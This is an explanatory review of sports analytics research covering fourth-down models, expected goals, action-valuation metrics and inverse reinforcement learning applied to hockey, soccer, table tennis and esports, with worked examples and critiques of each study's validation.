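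They measured the resulting uncertainty with a bootstrap, which simulates other sets of games that could have been played. They drew games at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, drew drives within each game in the same way, and fitted the model again. They did this 101 times and counted how many of the models rated each choice best. If a recommendation changes from one model to the next, it depends too much on which games happened to be played.

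In a 2023 game, New England trailed Indianapolis by four points and faced fourth-and-3 at the 17-yard line. Ben Baldwin's public model rated going for it a "strong" choice, with a gain of 3.6 percentage points over a field goal attempt. Brill, Yurko and Wyner estimated a gain of 1.1 points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 4 to a gain of 5. Going for it was the better choice in only 56 percent of their models.

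For 48 percent of all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, at least 83 percent of the models agreed on the best choice. For 27 percent of fourth downs, fewer than 67 percent of the models agreed, and the researchers class these recommendations as uncertain. The results still support the old finding that coaches are too cautious. Where the models agreed strongly, coaches chose correctly 91 percent of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49 percent of the time when they should have gone for it.

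The 27 percent is probably too low. A bootstrap captures the error from having a limited number of games, but not the error from information that all 101 models lack, such as which play the coach had in mind. Philadelphia's "tush push", in which teammates shove the quarterback forward, succeeds on fourth-and-1 far more often than the league's average play. More seasons of the same data would narrow the intervals without correcting the error from the missing information.

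### Expected goals and finishing skill

Goals are so rare in soccer that a player's or team's total depends heavily on luck. Expected goals (xG) give a steadier measure. An analyst trains a model on past shots, using features such as distance, angle and body part, and the model estimates the probability that a new shot goes in. Many commentators also use xG to judge finishing, by adding up the difference between what happened and what the model expected:

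GAX = Σ (Gᵢ − xGᵢ)

Gᵢ is 1 if shot i was a goal and 0 otherwise. GAX stands for "goals above expectation", and it assumes that xG is the chance that an average player would have scored from the same shot.

Davis and Robberechts (2024), in *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability*, assumed that finishing skill exists and asked why GAX might miss it. They trained an xG model on 43,110 open-play shots from the 2015/16 season of Europe's five biggest leagues. They then simulated seasons for players whose chance of scoring was a fixed percentage above the model's, repeating each simulation 10,000 times. A player 25 percent better than average, roughly Lionel Messi's career surplus, averaged 2.4 goals above expectation from 100 shots. The standard deviation was 3.0 goals, so luck could easily hide his skill. He had a 70 percent chance of beating his xG in at least four seasons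 out of five. For a player 10 percent better than average, with 125 shots a season, the chance was about 42 percent.

A player's finishing record also depends on which shots are counted. Over five Premier League seasons, Paul Pogba scored 17 goals from 242 open-play shots with a total xG of 20.85, which suggests he is a poor finisher, but he scored more than expected from 25 to 35 yards. Over the same seasons, Riyad Mahrez scored 14.61 more goals than expected, but only 9.03 more when his 17 deflected shots are excluded.

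More data would reduce the noise but not fix the third problem, which is that good finishers take more of the shots an xG model learns from. The model gives every shot equal weight, so a forward who takes 100 shots influences it ten times as much as a defender who takes ten. Its "average player" is therefore a better finisher than the average player. To measure the effect, Davis and Robberechts added simulated shots by strong finishers to the training data and recalculated Messi's GAX. With 4,000 extra shots from a finisher 25 percent better than average, his GAX for the same shots fell from 127.6 to 120.8.

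They then adjusted the model separately for nine groups of players, defined by position and by how often they shoot, using a technique from research on fairness in AI called multi-calibration. In their data, Messi scored 375 goals from 1,862 open-play shots, compared with 247.4 expected goals under the standard model. When they weighted each group by its number of players, his expected goals fell to 225.0 and his GAX rose from 127.6 to 150.0, an increase of over 17 percent. Compared with attackers who shoot often, his expected goals were 274.3, which gives a GAX of about 101. The size of Messi's advantage depends on the comparison group, and that choice is implicit in a standard xG model. The ranking of players is less sensitive to the adjustment, which hardly changed the order of those with at least five goals in the 2015/16 Premier League.

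The bias is appropriate for predicting how many of next season's shots will go in, because the model should then reflect the players who actually take them. Davis and Robberechts note that a model suited to this will be less suited to judging skill.

### Valuing every action

Shots are a small part of a match. Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2018), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, extended the idea to passes, dribbles, tackles and everything else a player does with the ball. Their framework is called VAEP, for "valuing actions by estimating probabilities". One model estimates the chance that a team will score within the next ten actions, and another the chance that it will concede. Both use the last three actions, including their type, location and result, as well as the score and the time. The value of action a is the change in the first probability minus the change in the second:

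V(a) = ΔP(score) − ΔP(concede)

Suppose a midfielder tries a pass through the defense into the penalty area. Before the pass, his team has a 0.030 chance of scoring and a 0.010 chance of conceding. If a teammate receives it, the chances become 0.080 and 0.006. The value is

(0.080 − 0.030) − (0.006 − 0.010) = 0.050 + 0.004 = 0.054

The pass adds about a twentieth of a goal. If an opponent intercepts it instead, the chances become 0.010 and 0.020, and the pass's value is −0.020 − 0.010 = −0.030.

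The same decision therefore gets credit or blame depending on how it turned out. *Valuing Players Over Time* (2022) separates the decision from its outcome by training one version of VAEP with the results of actions and one without them. If players complete this pass 40 percent of the time, the second version should value it at about 0.4 × 0.054 − 0.6 × 0.030 = 0.0036, whether or not the pass is completed. The paper calls this version "Intent VAEP", but it measures how well such a choice usually works out and contains no information about what the player wanted.

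VAEP can assign value to actions that older measures left out. In the build-up to a Barcelona goal at Real Madrid in 2017, Messi passed backwards, away from a crowded goalmouth. The pass raised the chance of scoring from 0.08 to 0.17, so VAEP valued it at 0.09. Aleix Vidal then scored, and VAEP valued his shot at 0.83. A miss would have been valued at −0.17. Decroos and colleagues acknowledge that good teammates make it easier to perform valuable actions, which makes comparisons between clubs difficult. VAEP is still used, for example as a test task in *A Universal Dense Football Event Representation Based on TabTransformer* (2026).

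### The Goal Impact Metric

VAEP looks ten actions ahead, whereas *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Ice Hockey for Context-Aware Player Evaluation* (Liu and Schulte, 2018) looks ahead to the next goal, however long it takes. The paper uses 3.4 million events from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. Its Q(s, a) is the probability that a team scores the next goal after action a in situation s. An action's impact is the change in Q since the previous event, and a player's Goal Impact Metric is the sum of his impacts over the season.

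Metrics of this kind use methods from reinforcement learning, which usually serve to teach programs to play well. Liu and Schulte used them only to describe how people play. Suppose a player carries the puck into the attacking zone. Half the time the next player shoots from a distance, after which the team has a 0.52 chance of scoring the next goal. Otherwise he passes to someone in front of the net, after which the chance is 0.58. Q-learning, a standard method for finding good play, would value the carry at 0.58, because it uses the value of the best next action. Liu and Schulte's method, Sarsa, uses the action the next player actually took, so its estimate settles at the average, 0.55. If players shoot from a distance too often, the metric gives the carry a lower value than it would have with teammates who made better choices.

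Taylor Hall ranked first, although he was not the top scorer. The metric correlated better overall with 12 standard statistics of success than six other measures did, and it also predicted later salaries well. These checks show that the metric agrees with what clubs already count and pay for, but not that it values each action correctly, since nobody knows the correct values.

### What follows an action and what it causes

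All these models estimate what happens after an action when the people who usually choose it choose it, and everyone then plays on as usual. Analysts often read the result as advice, but advice requires a different quantity. If Y is the result for the team, such as a goal scored or conceded, three quantities are easy to confuse:

- E[Y | s, a] is the average result in the recorded cases where someone chose action a in situation s. This is the observed action value.
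- E[Y(a) | s] is the average result if everyone in situation s had to choose a, and then played on as usual. This is the causal action value.
- Q∗(s, a) is the average result if the player chose a and his team then played as well as possible.

The midfielder's pass shows how far the observed value can be from the causal value. Suppose players try it in half of the situations that look alike in the event log, usually when they see an unmarked teammate. They complete it 40 percent of the time, so its observed value is 0.0036. The players who decline it usually see a marked teammate, and they would complete it only 25 percent of the time. For them it would be worth 0.25 × 0.054 − 0.75 × 0.030 = −0.009. The causal value is the average of the two groups, −0.0027. If a simple sideways pass leaves both chances unchanged, a coach who relies on the observed value and tells everyone to try the riskier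 pass will lose goals.

A pass has a different value if we assume the best play afterwards. For example, the receiver might usually shoot at once, even though a pass across the goal would raise the chance of scoring from 0.08 to 0.12. With best play, each completed pass into the area would then be worth 0.04 more, and the causal value would become positive. Opponents would also respond, which could lower that value again.

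The observed and causal values agree if the data record everything that affects both the choice and the result, and if there is enough overlap, meaning that players sometimes take each action in each kind of situation. Accurate prediction does not establish either condition. Decroos and colleagues sensibly tested VAEP by checking how well it forecast goals, because no record of true action values exists, but a model that forecast goals perfectly would still value the pass at 0.0036.

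### Reassigning kicks, choices and movements

In some newer work, researchers state the causal question first and then look for data that can answer it. In *The Counterfactual Combine*, Susmann and D'Alessandro (2026) asked how often NFL field goal attempts would have succeeded if different kickers had taken them. They analysed 9,786 attempts from 2013 to 2023 by the 46 kickers with at least 100 each, and adjusted for distance, weather, playing surface, stadium type and whether the game was in its last 30 seconds.

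One of their measures compares a kicker with the people who usually take kicks like his. Its formula is GAX divided by the number of attempts, and it has the same tilt toward those who kick most. Another measure compares his results with those expected if each of his kicks were taken by a kicker drawn at random from all 46, so that every kicker counts equally. This corrects the tilt but needs more overlap, because every kicker must have had some chance of attempting each type of kick. Coaches may avoid long attempts with a kicker they think is weak from a distance, which makes the estimates less certain.

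Justin Tucker was significantly better than expected on both measures. No kicker was significantly worse, which Susmann and D'Alessandro connect to teams rarely keeping poor kickers. The causal reading still assumes that nothing important is missing from the data. It also addresses only who should take a kick, not whether the coach should have ordered one.

In *Kicking for Goal or Touch?*, Watts and Pipping-Gamón (2026) studied a choice that rugby union teams face when they are awarded a penalty. A team can kick at goal for three points. It can also kick the ball out of play closer to the opponents' line and restart with a throw-in called a lineout, hoping to score a try, which is worth up to seven points with the kick that follows. The researchers estimated the value of lineouts from 132 English league matches and the value of kicks at goal from 13,338 attempts in other competitions.

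They applied the model to New Zealand's 24–17 win over South Africa in September 2025. South Africa chose a lineout from one penalty 40 metres out, which was worth an estimated 1.69 points, against 2.22 for a kick at goal. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 1.26 points in favour of the kick to 0.25 in favour of the lineout. The two teams chose the model's recommended option in 5 of the match's 13 decisions and gave up a total of 4.46 expected points in the other 8.

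That is weak evidence of bad decisions, because South Africa trailed by more than three points near the end, when a kick at goal could not have saved the match. *A Markov Chain Approach to Win Probability in Rugby Union* (2026) addresses this problem by including the score and the time. Watts and Pipping-Gamón also acknowledge selection bias, which arises because an action's results are visible only where someone chose it. Stronger teams take more of the lineouts near the opponents' line, and coaches may order a kick only when they think their kicker can make it. Both options may therefore look better than they would be for an average team, and the net effect on the comparison is unclear.

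In soccer, researchers are trying to value the movements of players without the ball, which depend heavily on what others do. In *Action valuation of on- and off-ball soccer players*, Nakahara, Tsutsui and colleagues (2023) valued each attacker separately. Because few players take any given action in any given situation, the researchers trained their model partly to give high values to the actions players took, assuming that professionals choose better than at random. This makes the values less useful for testing whether professionals choose well. Among 14 players, average values correlated strongly and negatively with goals scored (−0.76), partly because the model favoured defenders who pass a lot.

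*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) treated each possession as a game among all 22 players. The approach was inspired by Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy depends only on the current situation and no player could do better by changing his strategy alone. The data came from 95 matches in Japan's top league. A model that valued players separately rated running forward as the best movement in 99.21 percent of situations, which is hardly believable. In the new model, the direction most often rated best was the top choice in 17.63 percent of situations.

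More varied advice is not necessarily better, and the game theory may not explain any improvement, because the two models also differ in their rewards, design and training. Like Sarsa, the new method learns from the next action each player took rather than calculating an equilibrium, so it still describes the value of a movement when everyone plays as usual.

Ide and colleagues also set the rewards by hand, giving a weight of 1.0 to the value of a shot, −0.5 to a term for losing the ball without shooting, and 0.2 to having the ball in the attacking third. When they raised the last weight to 1.0, the best movement for one player changed from backward-right to forward-right. The player may have been acting on weights that differed from both sets.

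## Recovering rewards from hockey, soccer and table tennis records

Ide and colleagues decided by hand how much a soccer player should value having the ball near the opponents' goal. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates such weights from play. Researchers have applied it to professional hockey and soccer, to table tennis in a laboratory and to video games. Most wanted to rank players, describe tactics or build programs that play like people, and they chose checks that suit those purposes but rarely show whether the players pursue the estimated rewards.

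### Maximum-entropy IRL

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008, and Luo and colleagues used it for hockey. The method describes each state s by a list of features, such as whether the puck is in the attacking zone, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + … + θₖfₖ(s)

The analyst chooses the features, and the algorithm looks for the weights θ. A trajectory, written ζ, is a sequence of states and actions, and its reward r(ζ) is the sum of the rewards for the states along it. The probability of a trajectory is

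P(ζ) ∝ exp(r(ζ)) × T(ζ)

where T(ζ) is the product of the transition probabilities along the way. If the transitions make two trajectories equally likely, one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable as the other. This resembles Boltzmann-rational choice, except that the exponential applies to whole trajectories and not to single actions.

The algorithm seeks the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. It repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to the gradient, which has a simple form:

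gradient = observed feature count − expected feature count

The observed count is how much of a feature the average recorded trajectory contains, and the expected count is how much the model predicts with its current weights. Many patterns of behaviour could match the observed counts. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) explains that the method selects the one with the highest entropy, roughly the one that spreads probability most evenly.

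In an invented example, a team either plays the puck into the attacking zone and spends two time steps there, or stays out of the zone. Teams go in 80 percent of the time, so the observed average time in the zone is 1.6 steps. With θ = 0, the two trajectories are equally likely under the model, and the expected time is 1.0 step. The gradient is the difference, 0.6, so the algorithm raises θ. At θ = 0.69, going in is four times as likely as staying out, the expected time is 1.6 steps, and the algorithm stops.

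### A reward function for hockey teams

Luo and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because a hockey game has only a few goals among thousands of events. Metrics that reward only goals, such as the Goal Impact Metric, give similar values to most situations and favour attacking players. If professionals' behaviour shows which situations they want to be in, the learned rewards should also give credit for play far from the goal.

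The data come from the company Sportlogiq and cover 1,202 National Hockey League games between October 2018 and April 2019. They contain 4,534,017 events, or about 3,770 a game. Each event records the location, the time, the player with the puck and which of 27 types of action he took.

Following earlier hockey models, Luo and colleagues reduced these records to coarse states. Each state consists of the goal difference, the period, which of six rink regions the puck is in, whether the home or away team is involved, and whether a penalty has left one side short of players. This allows at most 1,836 combinations, plus two final states, one for a goal by each team. The researchers chose maximum-entropy IRL because its linear reward is easy to interpret and the method can handle millions of events.

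These simplifications limit how the rewards can be interpreted. The states leave out the positions of the other players, so a pass to an open teammate and a pass into a crowd can start from the same state. All 31 teams also share two reward functions, one for a generic home team and one for a generic away team. The rewards therefore can't show what any particular coach or player wanted, and Luo and colleagues suggest learning rewards for individual teams and players in future work.

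Standard maximum-entropy IRL handles one decision maker, but hockey has two teams. To learn the home team's rewards, Luo and colleagues first estimated how away teams usually act in each state and built those habits into the transition probabilities that the home team faces. They then swapped the roles to learn the away team's rewards. They could have assumed instead that each team plays its best against the other's ideal strategy, but they considered this less realistic because teams can observe only how opponents actually behave. They proved that if opponents keep to their habits, a strategy has the same value under given rewards in the simplified problem as in the full game.

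The proof starts from known rewards, so it does not show that the simplified problem works as well for inferring unknown ones. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) tested this with two simulated players on a grid of 20 squares. The single-agent method, which treated the opponent as part of the environment, estimated the rewards much less accurately than a method that modelled both players' strategies together. The single-agent method also failed to recover how likely shots were to succeed from different squares. The test suited the two-player method because the simulated players followed exact equilibrium strategies, which real hockey teams surely do not. Even so, the opponent's reasons for acting can carry information about the rewards, and the single-agent method ignores them. Newer theoretical work, such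 as *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also treats the inverse problem as a game.

### Why the algorithm missed the value of a goal

Plain maximum-entropy IRL did not recover the importance of goals. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to how rare goals are, which can make the gradient for the goal weight very small. Suppose that the transition probabilities alone would produce a goal in 0.5 percent of a team's spells with the puck, and that real teams score in 0.6 percent. The gradient for the goal weight then starts at only 0.001, compared with 0.6 for time in the attacking zone. If goals were the only feature, a weight of 0.18 would match the real scoring rate, so a goal would be worth less than a single time step in the attacking zone, which had a weight of 0.69.

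The trajectory formula adds to the problem. It raises the probability of every rewarding trajectory, including those that depend on a lucky bounce or a goalkeeper's mistake, as if players controlled these events. Under this model, a team that badly wanted goals would score far more often than real teams do, who rarely score however much they want to because their opponents are trying to stop them.

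Luo and colleagues therefore added the value of goals themselves. Their full method maximises

L(θ) + λk(r_θ, r_K)

L(θ) is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the weights account for the record. The rule reward r_K is 1 for a goal and 0 for everything else. The function k measures how similar the learned reward r_θ is to r_K, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much this similarity counts. The added term is a regulariser, which steers the estimate towards an answer they consider plausible. They also started the search from weights that match the rule reward.

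This is a sensible way to value hockey actions, since we already know that teams want goals. But the result is discouraging for inferring aims from behaviour. The importance of goals was the one part of the answer the researchers knew beforehand, and the method failed to find it in 4.5 million events.

### How well the rewards fit the play

To test the learned rewards, Luo and colleagues calculated the optimal policies for three reward functions and compared them with the recorded play, using negative log-likelihood and a distance between trajectories. A lower negative log-likelihood means that the policies make the recorded play more probable, and a lower distance means that the trajectories they generate are closer to the recorded ones.

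| Reward function | Negative log-likelihood | Trajectory distance |
|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 185.0 | 13.37 |
| Plain IRL | 53.9 | 9.71 |
| IRL with goals added | 49.5 | 7.77 |

The learned rewards fit much better than goals alone, but the algorithm adjusted their weights to this record, while the goal reward has no weights to adjust. Luo and colleagues do not report a test on held-out games. The poor score for goals could also come partly from the arbitrary choice to make a goal worth 1. If the policies choose noisily, as in the Boltzmann model, a goal worth 1 creates small gaps between Q-values and almost random choices. A goal worth 20 would rank the actions in the same order but predict that players choose the top-ranked action much more often.

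The fit probably improved from 53.9 to 49.5 because plain IRL never reached its best weights. Plain IRL aims only to fit the record, so if it had reached them, adding a regulariser that pulls the weights elsewhere should not have improved the fit. Luo and colleagues found that plain IRL's gradients kept oscillating and that it failed to converge completely, whereas the version with goals settled quickly.

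They also report that the learned rewards distinguish situations more sharply. The standard deviation of the Q-values is 1.22 with the learned rewards and 0.096 in Liu and Schulte's goal-based model. But the average Q-values are 5.19 and 0.42, so the standard deviation is 24 percent of the average in the first case and 23 percent in the second. Most of the difference may therefore be one of scale.

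### Player rankings and ice time

Luo and colleagues used the rewards mainly to rank players. The impact of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better it is than the average action in that state. A player's score is the sum of his impacts over the season, as in the Goal Impact Metric. They list forwards and defencemen separately because the two groups do different jobs and earlier methods favoured forwards.

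Anze Kopitar ranked first among the forwards, although his 60 points (goals plus assists) were the fewest of anyone in the top ten. Connor McDavid, who had 116 points, ranked eighth. On a combined list, 32 of the top 50 players were defencemen. Luo and colleagues compare this with the Goal Impact Metric, which had one defenceman in its top 50, and an older metric, Scoring Impact, which had none. They conclude that their method has no obvious bias towards any position.

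A team usually has twelve forwards, who share three places on the ice, and six defencemen, who share two. A defenceman therefore plays about 20 minutes of a 60-minute game on average, and a forward about 15. The score is a sum over a player's actions, so more ice time gives a player more chances to add to it. Defencemen are a third of these players but 64 percent of the top 50, and ice time could explain part of that.

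The correlations support this suspicion. Like Liu and Schulte, Luo and colleagues compared their scores with standard statistics, using 14 of them. Defencemen's scores correlated most strongly with games played (0.959, compared with 0.701 for goals). For forwards, the correlation with games played was 0.887. If the average player's impacts added up to zero, playing more would not by itself raise his score. Correlations this high suggest that most players' recorded actions counted as better than average, although good players also get more games.

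Luo and colleagues considered dividing the scores by ice time but decided against it, arguing that stronger players get more ice time, so dividing would shrink the differences between players. That is true, but the undivided score partly reflects what coaches already thought of their players. A score per minute would show what the learned rewards add to the coaches' judgement.

The method had the highest correlation of the eight compared on 10 of the 14 statistics. These included shifts per game and penalty minutes, which also tend to rise with ice time. A higher correlation with penalty minutes counted in the method's favour, even though penalties usually hurt the team. Points per game is a fairer comparison because it adjusts for the number of games played. The method also did best on this statistic, with correlations of 0.769 for forwards and 0.574 for defencemen, so its scores seem to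 reflect more than how many games a player appeared in. Minutes per game could still explain some of the correlation.

Plain IRL had not learned that goals matter, yet its scores for forwards had a correlation of 0.891 with points, against 0.908 when Luo and colleagues added goals. Correlation with points therefore barely distinguishes a reward function that includes the main aim of the sport from one that omits it. Scores early in the season also predicted the final scores well, but this doesn't validate the reward function either, because players who get a lot of ice time in October usually get a lot in March.

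VAEP, the soccer framework, did badly in the comparison. Its correlation with goals was 0.215 for forwards. Luo and colleagues explain that goals are so rare that VAEP gave similar values to all actions. But they could not make the public VAEP code work on a dataset of this size, so they built their own version with a neural network, trained for ten passes through the data. They justified using a neural network by citing the original work's finding that neural networks and decision trees performed about equally well. Their version may still have been weaker than the original, so the result is weak evidence about VAEP itself.

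### A table tennis player told to pursue a different aim

Researchers can run checks in a laboratory that they can't run in a league. For *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Muelling, Boularias and colleagues recruited five people who rarely played and three skilled club players. The other seven each played three games against one of the skilled players. In one game both sides tried to keep the rally going, in another only the participant played to win, and in the third both did. Sixteen cameras followed the ball and the players' upper bodies.

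Only one participant beat the opponent, winning 41 of their 75 rallies, and the researchers used his play in that game as the expert demonstration. The possible reward features included where the ball bounced on the table, its angles and speed, its distance from the opponent's racket and elbow, and whether it went against the direction of the opponent's movement. Another feature was whether the player won or lost the rally.

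Because people's responses in a rally are hard to model, the researchers did not simulate alternative strategies. They looked for rewards that would rate the expert's play above the play they had recorded from others. One of their three methods chooses the weights w that maximise

w · (F_E − F_N) − λ‖w‖²

The solution for the feature weights is w = (F_E − F_N)/2λ, where F_E is the expert's feature totals over the next few strokes, F_N is the other players' average totals from similar situations, and λ penalises large weights. Each feature's weight is therefore proportional to how much more of it the expert's play contained than the other players' did. If all the players tried equally hard to keep the ball on the table, a feature for doing so would get no weight, no matter how much they cared about it. Rawat and Rust report a related criticism, that margin methods treat the expert as a clear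 winner who must beat every alternative.

Winning the rally received the largest weight. The researchers had chosen the expert because he won, so his record was bound to contain more wins, and the large weight is weak evidence that the method succeeded where the hockey study had not. They left this feature out when they compared players.

The other weights fit a believable tactic. The expert drew the opponent into the corner with sharply angled balls to the backhand side, then sometimes played to the open side. The distance between the ball and the opponent's racket made little difference on average but a large difference just before the end of a rally. The methods gave similar results for these main features but differed on some smaller ones. For example, one gave a slight bonus for landing the ball close to the end of the table, while another gave a fairly large penalty.

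Muelling and colleagues tested the rewards on play they had left out of the fitting, each time either one of the losing players or the expert's cooperative game. They also held out 20 of the expert's competitive rallies. The gaps below come from the method in the formula, looking three strokes ahead.

| Play left out of the fitting | Points won and lost in the competitive game | Average reward below the expert's |
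|---|---|---|
| Novice 1 | 13–33 | 1.16 |
| Novice 2 | 17–33 | 0.07 |
| Novice 3 | 10–33 | 1.24 |
| Novice 4 | 5–33 | 0.86 |
| Novice 5 | 17–33 | 0.71 |
| Skilled player | 20–33 | 0.33 |
| Expert's cooperative game | – | 0.50 |

Under the estimated reward, Novice 2 scored almost as high as the expert and higher than the skilled player, yet won no more points than Novice 5. Muelling and colleagues suggest that this novice may have chosen shots as the expert did but hit them less accurately, or that the features may have missed a difference between the two. If the first explanation is right, the estimate correctly distinguished good choices from good results.

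That is hard to confirm because nobody recorded where the players were aiming. The researchers treated the place where the ball bounced as the player's choice, so execution error, the difference between where a player aims and where the ball goes, enters the estimated rewards as if it were a preference.

The cooperative game is better evidence that the rewards reflect aims, because a difference in ability cannot explain the result. The same expert scored 0.50 lower when he was trying to keep the rally going, and all three methods found a gap of at least this size. However, the opponent was also cooperating, so the expert faced easier balls as well as having a different aim.

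The study had only one expert and one opponent, so a preference for the backhand side might be the expert's lasting habit or a response to this opponent's weakness. Muelling and colleagues acknowledge that their model left out such weaknesses. The model also left out spin, which is hard to record, and the researchers chose rackets that prevented it. Players who normally rely on spin may have had to change their tactics.

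### Soccer plans and imitation

Rahimian and Toka (2021), in *Inferring the Strategy of Offensive and Defensive Play in Soccer*, estimated rewards for attacking and defending from event logs of Germany's Bundesliga. They used gradient-based IRL, which works on a fixed set of recorded matches and looks for reward weights under which small changes to a team's policy would gain it almost nothing. The highest-ranked teams had the largest weights on features known before the match, while the lowest-ranked teams put more weight on features that arise during it. They conclude that the best teams plan strategically in advance and the weakest plan for the short term.

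A simpler explanation is that weak teams fall behind more often, and a losing team has to attack more whatever its original plan. Its choices would then depend on events during the match even if its coach had prepared as carefully as any other. Comparing strong and weak teams when scores are level, or asking coaches for their plans before matches, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

In a simulation, researchers can know which plan a side is following. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, simulated 36 battles in a combat game and told one side to assault in 12, flank in 13 and fall back in 11. Their algorithm learned a reward function from each battle, and these rewards were informative enough to identify the strategy. This result supports using IRL to classify strategies, but it is not evidence that the learned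 rewards match what a real commander values.

The same soccer researchers later predicted attacking and defensive actions with 87 percent accuracy and forecast match outcomes better than bookmakers' odds (Rahimian, Mihalyi and Toka, 2024, *In-Game Soccer Outcome Prediction with Offline Reinforcement Learning*). These results are useful for forecasting but, as with the punting coach, do not establish what a team wants.

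Recent studies also use IRL to make simulated players more realistic. In *Construction of Football Agents by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wakabayashi, Yamazaki and Ohara (2025) noted that soccer programs tend to crowd around the ball or shoot too early, and blamed reward functions that give the same large bonus for a goal or a shot in every situation. They used tracking data from real matches to learn weights for features such as the distance to nearby teammates and defenders, the angle to the goal and the number of opponents in the way.

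As in the hockey study, the researchers added the official aim by hand, setting rewards for goals, shots, winning the ball and other events. They scaled the shot reward by how often real players shoot from each part of the field. They then compared the simulated players' movements and actions with real play. The learned rewards made the behaviour more realistic, as intended. But the researchers estimated the weights on positions alongside fixed rewards for goals and shots, so different fixed rewards could have led to different weights.

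In the thesis *Analyzing and Ranking Player Behaviours in RoboCup Soccer Simulation 2D*, Amini (2025) applied maximum-entropy IRL to a competition between soccer programs. Amini learned a reward function for each player and used the results to score actions with and without the ball. Amini also used a separate model to link play to the chance of winning, so the ranking did not depend on the inferred rewards alone.

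### Rewards for playing like a star

Video games keep far more detailed records than most sports, which makes it easier to study individuals. Luo and colleagues say the closest earlier work to theirs is *Beyond Winning and Losing* (2018), which inferred the motivations of World of Warcraft players. In *Scouting by Reward* (2026), Yan, Yang and colleagues learned a separate reward for each of five professional players of Counter-Strike 2, a team shooting game. They wanted to help clubs find the unknown player who plays most like their star.

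Their dataset had about 30 clips of the five professionals. It recorded each player's location, health, equipment, movement, aim and use of weapons. An AI model that can interpret video added a short description of the main actions about every two seconds.

Yan and colleagues used a version of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. One network tries to imitate the professional, and the other, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the real player. The reward for an action is

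R = −log(1 − D)

An action with D = 0.9 receives a reward of 2.30, and one with D = 0.1 receives 0.11. The system scores a candidate by averaging these rewards over a clip.

This reward measures how closely an action resembles the star's play, so a bad habit receives as much reward as a brilliant move if both are equally typical of the star. If the imitation became perfect, the discriminator could only guess, so D would be 0.5 everywhere and every action would receive a reward of 0.69. In simulated tasks with known rewards, *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that the discriminator outputs from a multi-player version of GAIL matched the true rewards less closely than the rewards inferred by a method designed to recover them.

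The clubs asked for resemblance, however, and Yan and colleagues tested it directly. They removed names and on-screen information from new clips and asked professional analysts from the esports club FNATIC to rate how closely each clip resembled each of the five players. On 50 clips, the system identified the right player 84 percent of the time and four analysts averaged 57 percent, while guessing would give 20 percent. The analysts were better at grading similarity. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.522 with the reference scores, compared with 0.447 for the system, which tended to give one player a high score and the rest almost nothing.

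The test covered one club and one map, Dust2. Yan and colleagues could not remove every distinctive weapon design or pair of gloves, and those that remained might have helped viewers recognise a player. Their published instructions for the video model name locations only on two other maps, so the model's descriptions may have added little on Dust2.

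## Do professionals choose as a computed optimum would?

An analyst who infers rewards from play usually assumes that the players choose well, apart from random slips. Economists have tested this assumption by taking the players' aim as given, calculating the best way to pursue it, and comparing that with what professionals do. A consistent gap suggests that the professionals don't choose optimally, provided that the analyst has identified their aim and calculated the optimum correctly.

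### Romer's test of fourth downs

Economists often assume that competition drives out firms that fail to maximise profits. Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, tested this on NFL teams, whose decisions during a game affect profits mainly through winning. NFL teams are a favourable case for this assumption because head coaches earned about $3 million a year on average, more than a fifth of the jobs changed hands each year, and every coach could study what the others did.

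The method starts with a value function for 101 situations, which are a first down at each yard line and two kinds of kickoff (the kick that restarts play after a score):

V(now) = E[P + B × V(next)]

P is the net points the team scores before the next situation. B is 1 if the team still has the ball then and −1 if the opponents have it. These values also count everything that follows the next score. Romer estimated them from 11,112 situations in the first quarters of 732 games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons. In the first quarter, a team that maximises points comes very close to maximising its chance of winning, because the clock and the score hardly matter yet.

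A first down on a team's own 1-yard line is worth −1.6 points, and one on the opponents' 1-yard line is worth 5.55. A team that scores then kicks off, and receiving a kickoff is worth 0.6 points to its opponents, so a field goal is worth a net 2.4 points and a touchdown about 6.4.

Teams went for it only 118 times in these first quarters, too few to show how often attempts succeed. Romer instead used 4,733 third-down plays and worked out what each would have been worth on fourth down. This avoids much of the selection bias in fourth-down attempts, because a team normally runs a play on third down whether or not its coach likes the odds. Teams gained the yards they needed on 64 percent of third-and-1 plays, 44 percent of third-and-5 plays and 34 percent of third-and-10 plays.

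Romer's analysis also assumes that third-down plays are a good guide to fourth-down plays. As a check, Romer looked at 1,338 actual fourth-down attempts from all four quarters and found almost the same average result as on third down. But coaches chose when to make those attempts, and if they picked favourable moments, the attempts they declined might have gone worse.

### How large was the gap?

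The clearest case is a fourth down two yards from the opponents' goal line. A field goal is almost certain and worth 2.4 points. An attempt at a touchdown succeeds about 45 percent of the time. If it fails, the opponents take over two yards from their own goal line, which is such a bad position that it is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. Going for it is therefore worth

0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 ≈ 3.7 points

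The extra 1.3 points raise the chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. The attempt would be the better choice even if it succeeded only 19 percent of the time. Teams faced this decision nine times in the sample and kicked every time.

Over the whole field, going for it was better on average on 1,068 fourth downs, and teams kicked on 959 of them. On the 1,604 fourth downs where kicking was better, they went for it only nine times. Nearly all the errors were therefore kicks. They had little effect in total because few plays in a game involve this choice. Romer estimated that better decisions would raise a team's chance of winning by about 2.1 percentage points a game, or roughly one more win every three seasons.

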